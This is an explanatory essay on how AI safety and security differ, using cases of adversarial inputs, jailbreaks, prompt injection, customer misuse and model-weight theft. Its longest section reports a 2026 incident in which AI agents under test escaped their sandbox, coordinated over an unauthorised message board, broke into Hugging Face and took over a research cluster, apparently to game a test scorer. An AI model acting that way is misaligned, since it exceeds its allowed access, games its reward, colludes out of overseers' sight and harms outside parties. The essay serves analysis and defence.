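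The min-max formula still averages over patients. The attacker chooses the change but not the patient, so a model could have a low score and still be easy to fool in a few cases. The formula also protects only against changes in the set S, which is the threat model in mathematical form. Mądry and colleagues limited how far an attacker could alter each pixel, so their results would not cover one who pasted a sticker over part of the picture.

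Finding the worst change is usually too hard, so they searched for it by altering a picture step by step in the direction that raised the loss. For several pictures, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were so similar that they conjectured that no attack using the same kind of information would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated worse cases. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best program for handwritten digits was right more than 89 per cent of the time, but their program for small colour photographs was right only 46 per cent of the time. These results are from 2017 and provide little evidence of how well current models resist attack.

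The formula is an imperfect boundary between fields. Mądry and colleagues trace this type of problem back to the statistician Abraham Wald, so it belongs to statistics as much as to security. An engineer who fears a single catastrophic accident may also want a limit on the worst case, even when there is no attacker.

### One failure in a million

Take a model that fails on one random input in a million. If its users send 10,000 random queries a day, the developers should expect one failure every 100 days. An attacker who tries a million random inputs finds at least one failure with a probability of

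1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Three million tries would raise this to 95 per cent.

The users also send a million queries in 100 days, so they have the same 63 per cent chance of running into a failure. The attacker is faster, since a million queries take less than three hours at 100 a second, but the main difference is what happens after a failure. Users who hit the failure move on, and the rate stays at one in a million. The attacker keeps the input and can send it 10,000 times the next day, causing 10,000 failures, compared with an average of 0.01 by chance alone. Qi and colleagues likewise say that an attacker may be able to exploit a one-in-a-million failure every time.

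This assumes that the same input always fails, that the attacker can recognise a failure, and that nobody notices a million odd queries. Developers can make each of these less likely, for example by limiting how many queries one account can send. But attackers rarely need to search at random. With a copy of the model, they can use a step-by-step search like the one above, which may take far fewer tries.

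Making the model more reliable therefore helps much more against accidents than against attacks. If the developers halve the failure rate, accidents fall to one every 200 days. But the attacker only needs about three more hours to make two million tries instead of one million, which gives the same chance of success as before. A successful attack can still do as much damage.

Attackers can also undermine calculations about backup systems. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But an attacker who can switch off both can make them fail at the same time. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) cites the first reported cyberattack on a safety instrumented system, the equipment that shuts down an industrial plant when conditions become dangerous. It argues that such systems need security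 measures because an attack can invalidate the case for believing they are safe.

### What counts as evidence

Random testing works well against accidents, because a long enough run without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Qi and colleagues think such estimates are generally reliable when there is enough data, because accidental faults stay fairly stable over time, although rare surprises still happen. The estimate is of little use against attackers, because they do not pick their inputs at random and they change their methods.

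In a passage quoted in MedCrypt's *Happy Final FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance Day to Those Who Celebrate*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a medical device security incident from past data or modelling. It told manufacturers to consider exploitability instead, meaning whether somebody could make use of a weakness. MedCrypt had heard manufacturers ask why anyone would want to hack their device, or object that the hacker would have to be within 60 feet. It warned that such estimates of probability would no longer be enough.

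FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), separates the security assessment from the assessment of other software risks. A device with a high software risk may have a low cybersecurity risk, or the reverse. A simple thermometer with no network connection needs few security controls, but it needs more if the manufacturer connects it to other devices or uses it to control a critical process.

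Security testers try to break the system, and one success may be enough to show that the defence is inadequate. Qi and colleagues describe security evaluation as more binary than safety evaluation, because researchers largely discount a defence once somebody has found a way past it. If the testers fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the defence may be good or the testers may have lacked the time, skill or access that a real attacker would have.

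Developers commonly train chatbots to refuse harmful requests by collecting examples of such requests and lowering the chance that the model answers them. Determined attackers still get past this training, and critics sometimes conclude that it is worthless. Qi and colleagues reply that it reduces accidental harm, and that developers should assess its effects on accidents and attacks separately. They cite work by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found in 2019 that a defence attackers could bypass still helped image-recognition programs cope with common distortions.

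### Repairs and disclosure

If only chance triggers a fault, developers can use its past frequency to estimate the harm of delaying a repair. If it causes one failure every 100 days, they might warn users and include the repair in the next planned update. Once an attacker may know about the fault, its past frequency is a poor guide to how often it will occur next week. The FDA lists secure and timely patching among its security objectives for medical devices. It also warns that security controls may become less effective as new methods of attack emerge, so manufacturers must keep working on security after a device goes on sale.

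A hurried repair is risky because retraining a model to fix one input may change its answers to others. The hospital would therefore have to repeat its accuracy tests while the vulnerability remained open. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which repairing one flaw creates a new safety risk or a new way in for attackers. Qi and colleagues say patching has received less attention in AI security than in conventional information security, but they expect it to become more important.

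Safety and security measures can conflict even when both work as planned. Locking an account after three wrong passwords keeps out an intruder, but it may also keep out a nurse in an emergency. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* sorts common conflicts by the stage of development or use at which they occur. It bases its suggestions for resolving them on defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection.

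Disclosure is simpler for accidents. If one hospital finds that the dosing program fails on a particular combination of test results, telling every other hospital helps them avoid the failure. But if attackers could enter those results on purpose, they could use the same announcement to cause the failure. Security researchers commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish the details once a fix is available.

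Qi and colleagues find a similar problem in nuclear diplomacy. When the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, those for safety were often easier to share than those for security, because security information could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The negotiators had to be clear about which they meant, but Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both. An agreement on "AI safety" could have the same problem if one country took the phrase to include security and another did not.

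Some security information should be shared, though. The FDA wants manufacturers to tell users about a device's connections, security controls and potential risks, because a hospital cannot protect a connection it doesn't know about.

### Who is responsible

Governments often give the two jobs to different people. Qi and colleagues point out that in aviation, safety rules cover matters such as the standard of equipment and operating procedures, while security relies on passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers. The two systems need different expertise and resources.

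A general duty to manage risk may not be enough to get security taken seriously. The FDA's quality rules already required American medical device manufacturers to manage risks, but the agency still had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit information about the devices' cybersecurity, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023). Qi and colleagues see this as a reason to name both safety and security explicitly in AI policy. The FDA now describes cybersecurity as part of device safety, which shows that a regulator can treat security as part of safety and still set separate requirements for it.

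The difference may also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues stress that US law on AI liability is unsettled, but they compare two cases. If a company releases a model with no guardrails and a failure of the model injures somebody, a court could hold the company liable. If the company follows best practice but users deliberately bypass the guardrails and put the model to harmful use, a court might decide that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the injury. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for resisting such attacks, which makes it hard to show that the company fell short of one.

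Companies therefore have a reason to describe a failure as an attack, much as Gieryn's scientists protected their independence by placing blame elsewhere. But the argument is weaker if the attack was easy to foresee. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says manufacturers should treat exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable way for a device to fail, and design for it. The guidance is nonbinding and covers only medical devices. Even so, a manufacturer that knowingly left a weakness open would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a criminal to use it.

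## Which problems do safety and security researchers both claim?

Safety and security researchers both study the six problems below. The tests of cause (whether somebody meant harm) and direction (whether the system did the harm or suffered it) are harder to apply to these problems than to a worn-out sensor or a stolen password.

### Inputs altered to fool a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as a model that labels photographs of retinas as healthy or diseased. Suppose an insurer uses one to decide which treatments to pay for, and a clinic changes a few pixels in photographs of healthy eyes so that the model labels them diseased. This is a security problem by both tests, because the clinic acted deliberately and exploited somebody else's system. Qi and colleagues class such changes as attacks on integrity. If the clinic then operates on the healthy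 eyes, there is also a safety problem at that second stage, by the test of direction, as there was with the forged blood test.

A smudge on the camera lens could produce the same wrong answer as a deliberately altered input. Judged by its cause, the error would then be a safety problem, although the weakness in the model is the same. This helps explain why both fields study that weakness. Lin and colleagues list defences against altered inputs under security, but note that Hendrycks and others had put the subject under safety.

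Whether adversarial examples are labeled a safety problem or a security problem makes little difference to who does the work. Adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, changes the model's weights, so the people who train the model have to do it. A security team can protect photographs from tampering on their way to the model, for instance by having the camera attach a message authentication code to each one.

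### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a security problem by the test of cause, because the user deliberately tries to get around the model's training. By the test of direction, it is a safety problem if the harm is a bomb that somebody builds with the model's help, because the system has harmed the outside world, but a security problem if the harm is the damage to the model's ability to refuse, because an outsider has harmed the system.

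Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Critics argue that the answers researchers usually get from jailbroken chatbots, such as instructions for building a bomb, are too naive and impractical to be dangerous. The security reply is that the developer meant the safeguard to work, so breaking it is a failure even if the answer is useless. On this view, researchers can study attacks and defences without first settling how much harm each answer would do. Qi and colleagues accepted in 2024 that the harm from jailbroken models was moderate, but they expected it to grow as models became more powerful and wanted researchers to learn how to protect safeguards before then.

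Suppose the hospital gives patients a chatbot and trains it never to discuss changing a dose. A patient tricks it into reciting the dosing table from the leaflet in the drug's box. The critics are right that nobody is worse off. But if the hospital later lets the chatbot adjust doses, the same trick could kill someone. The security reply also has a weakness, because it treats every broken rule as a failure. The hospital still has to estimate the harm, as the critics do, to decide which failure to repair first.

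The critics' case has weakened since 2024, at least for hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards broke into another company's systems, an incident described below. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked computers outside their assigned task in the same kind of hacking test. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut that rate to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. So a model without safeguards can now do real damage, and safeguards can prevent much of it. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because OpenAI itself had left the safeguards off and nobody had to break them, and it is not evidence about bombs.

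Whether a broken safeguard is a failure in itself depends on what the developer committed to providing, so no experiment can settle the question. Cisco, which sells security products, takes the security view in its classification of AI risks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists getting past a model's safety constraints as a method of attack, whatever the model then produces, and lists 25 categories of harmful content separately.

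Model trainers teach the model to refuse, and other staff run filters on its inputs and outputs. Security specialists seem to have had little part in the early work. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about attacks on AI. A word count is a crude measure, but they also found that early tests of chatbots with hostile questions seldom used the attacks that security researchers already knew. They advise testers to state which kind of attacker they have in mind.

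### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses. Hidden instructions could make it produce a link that, when clicked, sent the user's conversation to an attacker. Attackers can also use the technique to corrupt a model's answers or to keep it busy with pointless tasks, so it threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability.

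Prompt injection falls under security by both tests, but safety researchers also have a claim to it because the attack relies on a model that is too ready to obey. Lin and colleagues count an overly trusting model as a safety weakness that attackers can exploit, and the same weakness can cause an accident. For example, a hospital assistant summarising a patient's notes might find a doctor's message to a colleague, "double the evening dose if the next test is low". If the assistant doubles the dose at once, the patient may bleed. That would be a safety failure by the test of cause, because nobody planted the message.

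Researchers disagree about what "prompt injection" covers. Chang and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for a user typing instructions that override a model's safety rules, which many other researchers would call a jailbreak. A company that makes one team responsible for prompt injection therefore has to say whether that includes jailbreaks.

Security engineers can screen the material an assistant receives and limit what it can do, for example by requiring a doctor's approval for any change of dose. Trainers can teach the model which instructions to ignore. After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI began building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because some of its agents had taken orders from one another.

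### Harmful use by a customer who breaks into nothing

Suppose a swindler pays for a chatbot account and asks the model to help write friendly letters to elderly people from an invented hospital charity. He logs in with his own password, and the model never refuses, because each letter looks harmless.

The test of cause gives no clear answer, since the swindler meant harm and the developer did not. The swindler also fits neither of Lin and colleagues' two definitions, because he intends harm but attacks no part of the system. For chatbots, Lin and colleagues class training a model not to produce inherently harmful instructions as safety, and preventing deliberate misuse, such as writing disinformation or malicious code, as security. The letters are closer to the security examples, even though they don't fit the definition of security.

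This is a safety problem by the test of direction, because the harm runs from the system to the people who receive the letters. Qi and colleagues also regard malicious use as directly opposed to the aims of AI safety. A determined swindler might try a jailbreak if the model refused, but here the model does not refuse.

Model trainers can't do much about a scammer who uses a model to write fake charity letters, since real charities send similar letters and a model that refused to write them would be useless to honest customers. Security engineers have no break-in to investigate. The scammer is easier to spot from the pattern of his requests, such as hundreds of letters from one account under a dozen charity names. Companies therefore need a misuse team that looks for customers using the product to hurt others and can close their accounts. Software can do part of this work. For example, OpenAI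 automatically detects potentially dangerous hacking requests from ordinary customers and blocks them before they reach the model. Such screening can also stop honest people, because an engineer testing a hospital's own network may ask the same questions as an attacker.

### Theft of model files

A model file contains the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Stealing the file is a security problem under both tests, because the thief acts deliberately and the loss falls on the system's owner. The two tests' results match more closely here than in the other five cases.

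If an employee publishes a model's file by mistake, the test of cause would class this as a safety problem, but the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, includes leaks of a model's source code in its definition of security. Someone can also copy a model without touching the file, by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. Lin and colleagues count this as theft too, although the culprit may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into any system.

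Safety researchers care about the theft of model weights because the thief gets the model without the filters, standing instructions and account checks that run on the developer's computers. Some safeguards are part of the weights, but the stolen model still lacks much of the protection that OpenAI measured in its Codex experiments.

Security teams protect model files by controlling access to them, which can also serve safety. After the July intrusion, OpenAI moved all versions of the research model mainly responsible into restricted storage and removed the copies kept elsewhere. This was meant to prevent the model from harming outsiders as well as to prevent its theft.

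### An AI agent that breaks in although nobody told it to

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools and work through long tasks without supervision. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and kept the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet.

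From 8 July, agents got around these controls. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

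Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

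The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents had worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. In both accounts, the agents used Hugging Face to try to improve their scores.

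Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions.

A test based on human intent works poorly for this case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. By that test the intrusion was an accident, like the dosing program's midnight bleeding. But Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Under the test, Hugging Face would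 have had a security problem on 16 July, when it announced the intrusion, and a safety problem on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward, although the damage and the necessary repairs were the same on both days.

Calling the incident an accident could also lead to the wrong defences, because the agents searched for weaknesses, then shared and combined what they found. Hugging Face needed the same protection against them as against human intruders.

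Unlike human attackers, though, OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their own test scores. The min-max formula assumes an attacker who wants to cause the greatest possible loss, but here Hugging Face's loss was a by-product. OpenAI can therefore reduce the danger by removing the agents' reason to attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

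The relevant intent may have been the agents' own. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August investigation contradicts the first statement. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their tasks, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in, while a few declined. It is unsettled whether such reasoning amounts to an intention to do harm. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders), but some researchers argue for treating an AI system itself as an adversary.

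The result of the test of direction depends on whose system is considered. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed an outside company, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system was broken into by outsiders. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. Neither half of the test fits that attack well, because the harm came from inside the company and stayed there.

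### Who takes charge inside a company

OpenAI had treated the early signs as a conventional security problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, the security team took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had another route to the internet.

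Closing the weaknesses, a sensible response to an outside attacker, was not enough here because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents and the company soon started more of them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and alignment. The security lesson is to use several independent controls, so that one undiscovered flaw does not let an agent out. The alignment lesson concerns training. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that the research model tried to probe forbidden parts of its environment more often as one training run went on, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. A security team would be unlikely to discover that by examining the network. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such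 incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover these questions, so the training explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). It is writing rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Its monitoring system now alerts researchers and security engineers together. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alert more than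 a day before the breach, but it made that assessment afterwards, knowing what to look for.

Companies that only buy AI systems face the same question of who should respond, and the standard catalogues of attacks cover only part of it. Chang and colleagues compared several and judged that MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists, which security teams use widely, cover attacks on AI but not harmful content. In their view, the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly covers both. Cisco has an interest in the comparison, in which its own framework received full marks on all seven criteria. If the judgement is right, a security team that worked only from MITRE ATLAS or OWASP would have instructions for prompt injection but none for harmful content such as the swindler's letters.

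Companies divide the work in different ways, but the available defences suggest the teams in the last column.

| Case | Test of cause | Test of direction | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs altered to fool a classifier | Security, or safety if the change was accidental | Security, then safety if somebody is hurt | Model trainers, with security teams protecting the inputs |
| Jailbreaks | Security | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for harm done with the answer | Model trainers and misuse teams, with security specialists testing the safeguards |
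| Prompt injection | Security, or safety if nobody planted the instruction | Security | Security teams and model trainers |
| Harmful use by a customer who breaks into nothing | No clear answer, because the customer meant harm and the developer did not | Safety | Misuse teams |
| Theft of model files | Security, or safety if an employee leaked them by mistake | Security | Security teams |
| Intrusion by an AI agent that nobody directed | Safety, if only human intent counts | Safety for the developer, security for the victim | Model trainers and security teams together |

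## What do engineers from aviation and other hazardous industries say about AI safety?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided it needed several independent controls, as well as rules about who could stop a test. Engineers who work on aircraft and chemical plants have followed similar principles for decades. Their profession, safety engineering, began around 1950 in response to the dangers of space flight and military technology (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Some safety engineers now complain that AI developers use the field's vocabulary without its methods.

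### From losses to a safety case

Safety engineers begin with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to its causes. For the hospital's dosing program, they would go through five steps:

1. They name the losses to avoid, here a patient's death or serious injury from a bleed or a clot.
2. They look for hazards, which are situations that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the patient's blood is too thin at any hour of the day or night.
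3. They set requirements that prevent each hazard or limit the damage. The program might have to keep the patient's clotting within safe limits for all 24 hours and refuse any dose above a fixed maximum.
4. They gather evidence that the system meets the requirements, for instance by testing patients' blood through the night in a small, closely watched trial.
5. They set out the argument and the evidence in a document called a safety case, and defend it to a regulator.

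The second step would probably have exposed the midnight bleeding, because it makes somebody ask about the hours that the program's target ignores.

Engineers have standard ways of finding the causes of hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each planned action and asks what would happen if there were more or less of it, or if it came early, late or not at all. A fault tree starts from a hazard and traces the combinations of faults that could produce it. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses suggests a dangerous one once in 1,000 recommendations, and the doctor who checks them misses one in 20 of these. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous dose gets through once in 20,000 recommendations. But if the program and the doctor both rely on the same wrong laboratory result, the doctor may approve nearly every dangerous dose. Engineers call this a common cause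 failure, and it can make two safeguards little more effective than one.

The risk from a hazard combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers usually try first to eliminate the hazard, then to make the harm less likely or less severe, after which whoever is responsible for the system must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The British rule is that this risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth.

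Engineers can sometimes calculate how much they need to reduce a risk. If the dosing program would endanger patients 50 times a year without protection, and the regulator will tolerate one such event in 100 years, a device that blocks excessive doses must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. It can therefore fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. This requirement falls in the third of four safety integrity levels, which covers reduction factors from 1,000 to 10,000.

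A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers are supposed to start writing the document early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. A badly done safety case becomes what critics call "paper safety", a formality for approving a decision somebody has already made.

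### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate and manage it. Safety differs from reliability because an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was that the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such a signal, and both the legs and the software had worked as specified.

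A system can also be safe without being reliable. A dosing pump that stops and calls a nurse at the slightest sign of a problem is unreliable, but it may be quite safe if a nurse is always nearby.

Traditional safety analysis dealt mostly with failures, and McDermid and colleagues say it tended to assume that a system working as intended was safe. The car industry now has a standard on the "safety of the intended function", which covers harm from a system that has not broken down. Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, from the software up to managers and regulators. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon.

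### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

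| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other". The software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one. |
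| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicted a collision with a bicycle and held off braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel. |

Uber's perception software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. This was partly a design choice, since Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet another part of the company had identified this hazard and trained operators to watch for it, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

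The NTSB expected an experimental system to make such mistakes, and was more concerned with what Uber had put in place to catch them. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. If braking within this limit could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

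The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what this cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

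Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

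The supervision faults involved both the operator and her managers. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and the division that ran the tests had no safety department.

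The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with operators' complacency among the contributing factors, and blamed these on an inadequate safety culture.

The crash supports Leveson's view. The software reported no sensor or system failures, and it delayed the braking as its designers intended. Not every part met its specification, since the operator broke the rule against using a phone. But Uber had relied on the operator to do the emergency braking, a job people do badly when they are rarely needed. The NTSB cites research showing that operators get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer, so more reliable software could have made the supervision worse.

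Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car and set up a safety department. An engineer who looked only at the perception fault would have had no reason to make the last three changes.

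### Two communities with one name

When a member of a mailing list for safety engineers recommended an AI safety researcher's website, Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist based in Germany, replied that the term "AI safety" "may or may not have anything to do with safety as ...". His message, *AI and safety* (2018), quoted a list of research topics that ranged from corrupted training data to the control of superintelligent machines. Safety usually means avoiding harm to people, property or the environment, and Ladkin found nothing in the list that connected the topics to such harm. He wondered whether the researchers really meant reliability.

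Ladkin had a point about corrupted data, which harms nobody until a system acts on it. But "reliability" is a poor name for the other problems on the list, which included unwanted side effects and keeping systems under human control. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while cleaning a floor may be reliable. The fault is in a specification that leaves out the vase, and safety engineers who follow Leveson also worry about such omissions.

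The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) was more hopeful. Francis Rhys Ward wrote it after working on York's programme for assuring autonomous systems, shortly before starting a doctorate at Imperial College London on safe and trusted AI. He described one community that sets safety requirements for present and near-term machines and gathers evidence that the machines meet them, and another that studies the consequences of AI that might become more intelligent than people. He illustrated the second community's concerns with a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because it could not fetch the coffee while off. Ward thought that safety engineers needed to learn about such problems and that their methods might help solve them.

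### "Safety revisionism"

By then, critics had begun to ask whether the newer community's concepts could explain real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied the categories of Amodei and colleagues to several cases, including the Tempe crash. Uber was testing an unfinished car among the public to collect data, which fits "safe exploration". The distracted operator seems to fit another problem in the AI literature, "absent supervision". But Uber already had equipment to monitor its operators and rarely used it, so a better technical mechanism would have helped little. Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers pay too much attention to the developer's design and too little to engineering practice, management and the people affected.

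Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding when they report that it named inadequate safety culture as the official cause. Their argument still holds, because the NTSB did trace several contributing failures to inadequate safety culture. Their paper is good evidence that the categories can miss important causes, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because they chose cases to fit three of the categories.

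In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones that make it easier to put AI into military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Some engineers from hazardous industries say AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still be hazardous. The engineers also point to the term "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model, often without saying where the model will be used or whom the answers could hurt.

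Khlaaf and Myers West's most important example is the safety case. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set a target for how well its safeguards should hold up. In established practice, a public decision about tolerable risk comes first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought experts should measure risks but that, in a democracy, others should decide which to accept. AI has no such agreed limit, so Khlaaf and Myers West think the companies are setting their own.

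This is a serious objection, because without a limit nobody can tell whether a safety case has succeeded. The charge about alignment is weaker, because what Amodei and colleagues call "negative side effects" already covers a system that does damage while achieving its goal. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that people in AI safety use fears of extinction and of an arms race with China to speed up the adoption of AI. That isn't true of everyone in the field, since Krueger wants to end the race to superintelligence.

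Feakins and colleagues, all based at York's doctoral training centre for safe AI, make a milder criticism. They accept that AI researchers test models rigorously, but object that most safety cases for advanced AI begin after the model is built and rely on tests having found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

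### Models with no fixed use

AI developers can reply that a hazard analysis needs a specific use, and a general-purpose model does not have one. The same model may write wedding speeches, summarise patients' notes and check the design of a bridge. Customers may also retrain it for purposes the developer never hears about. Nobody could list the hazards of every use, so developers look instead at the worst things the model can do.

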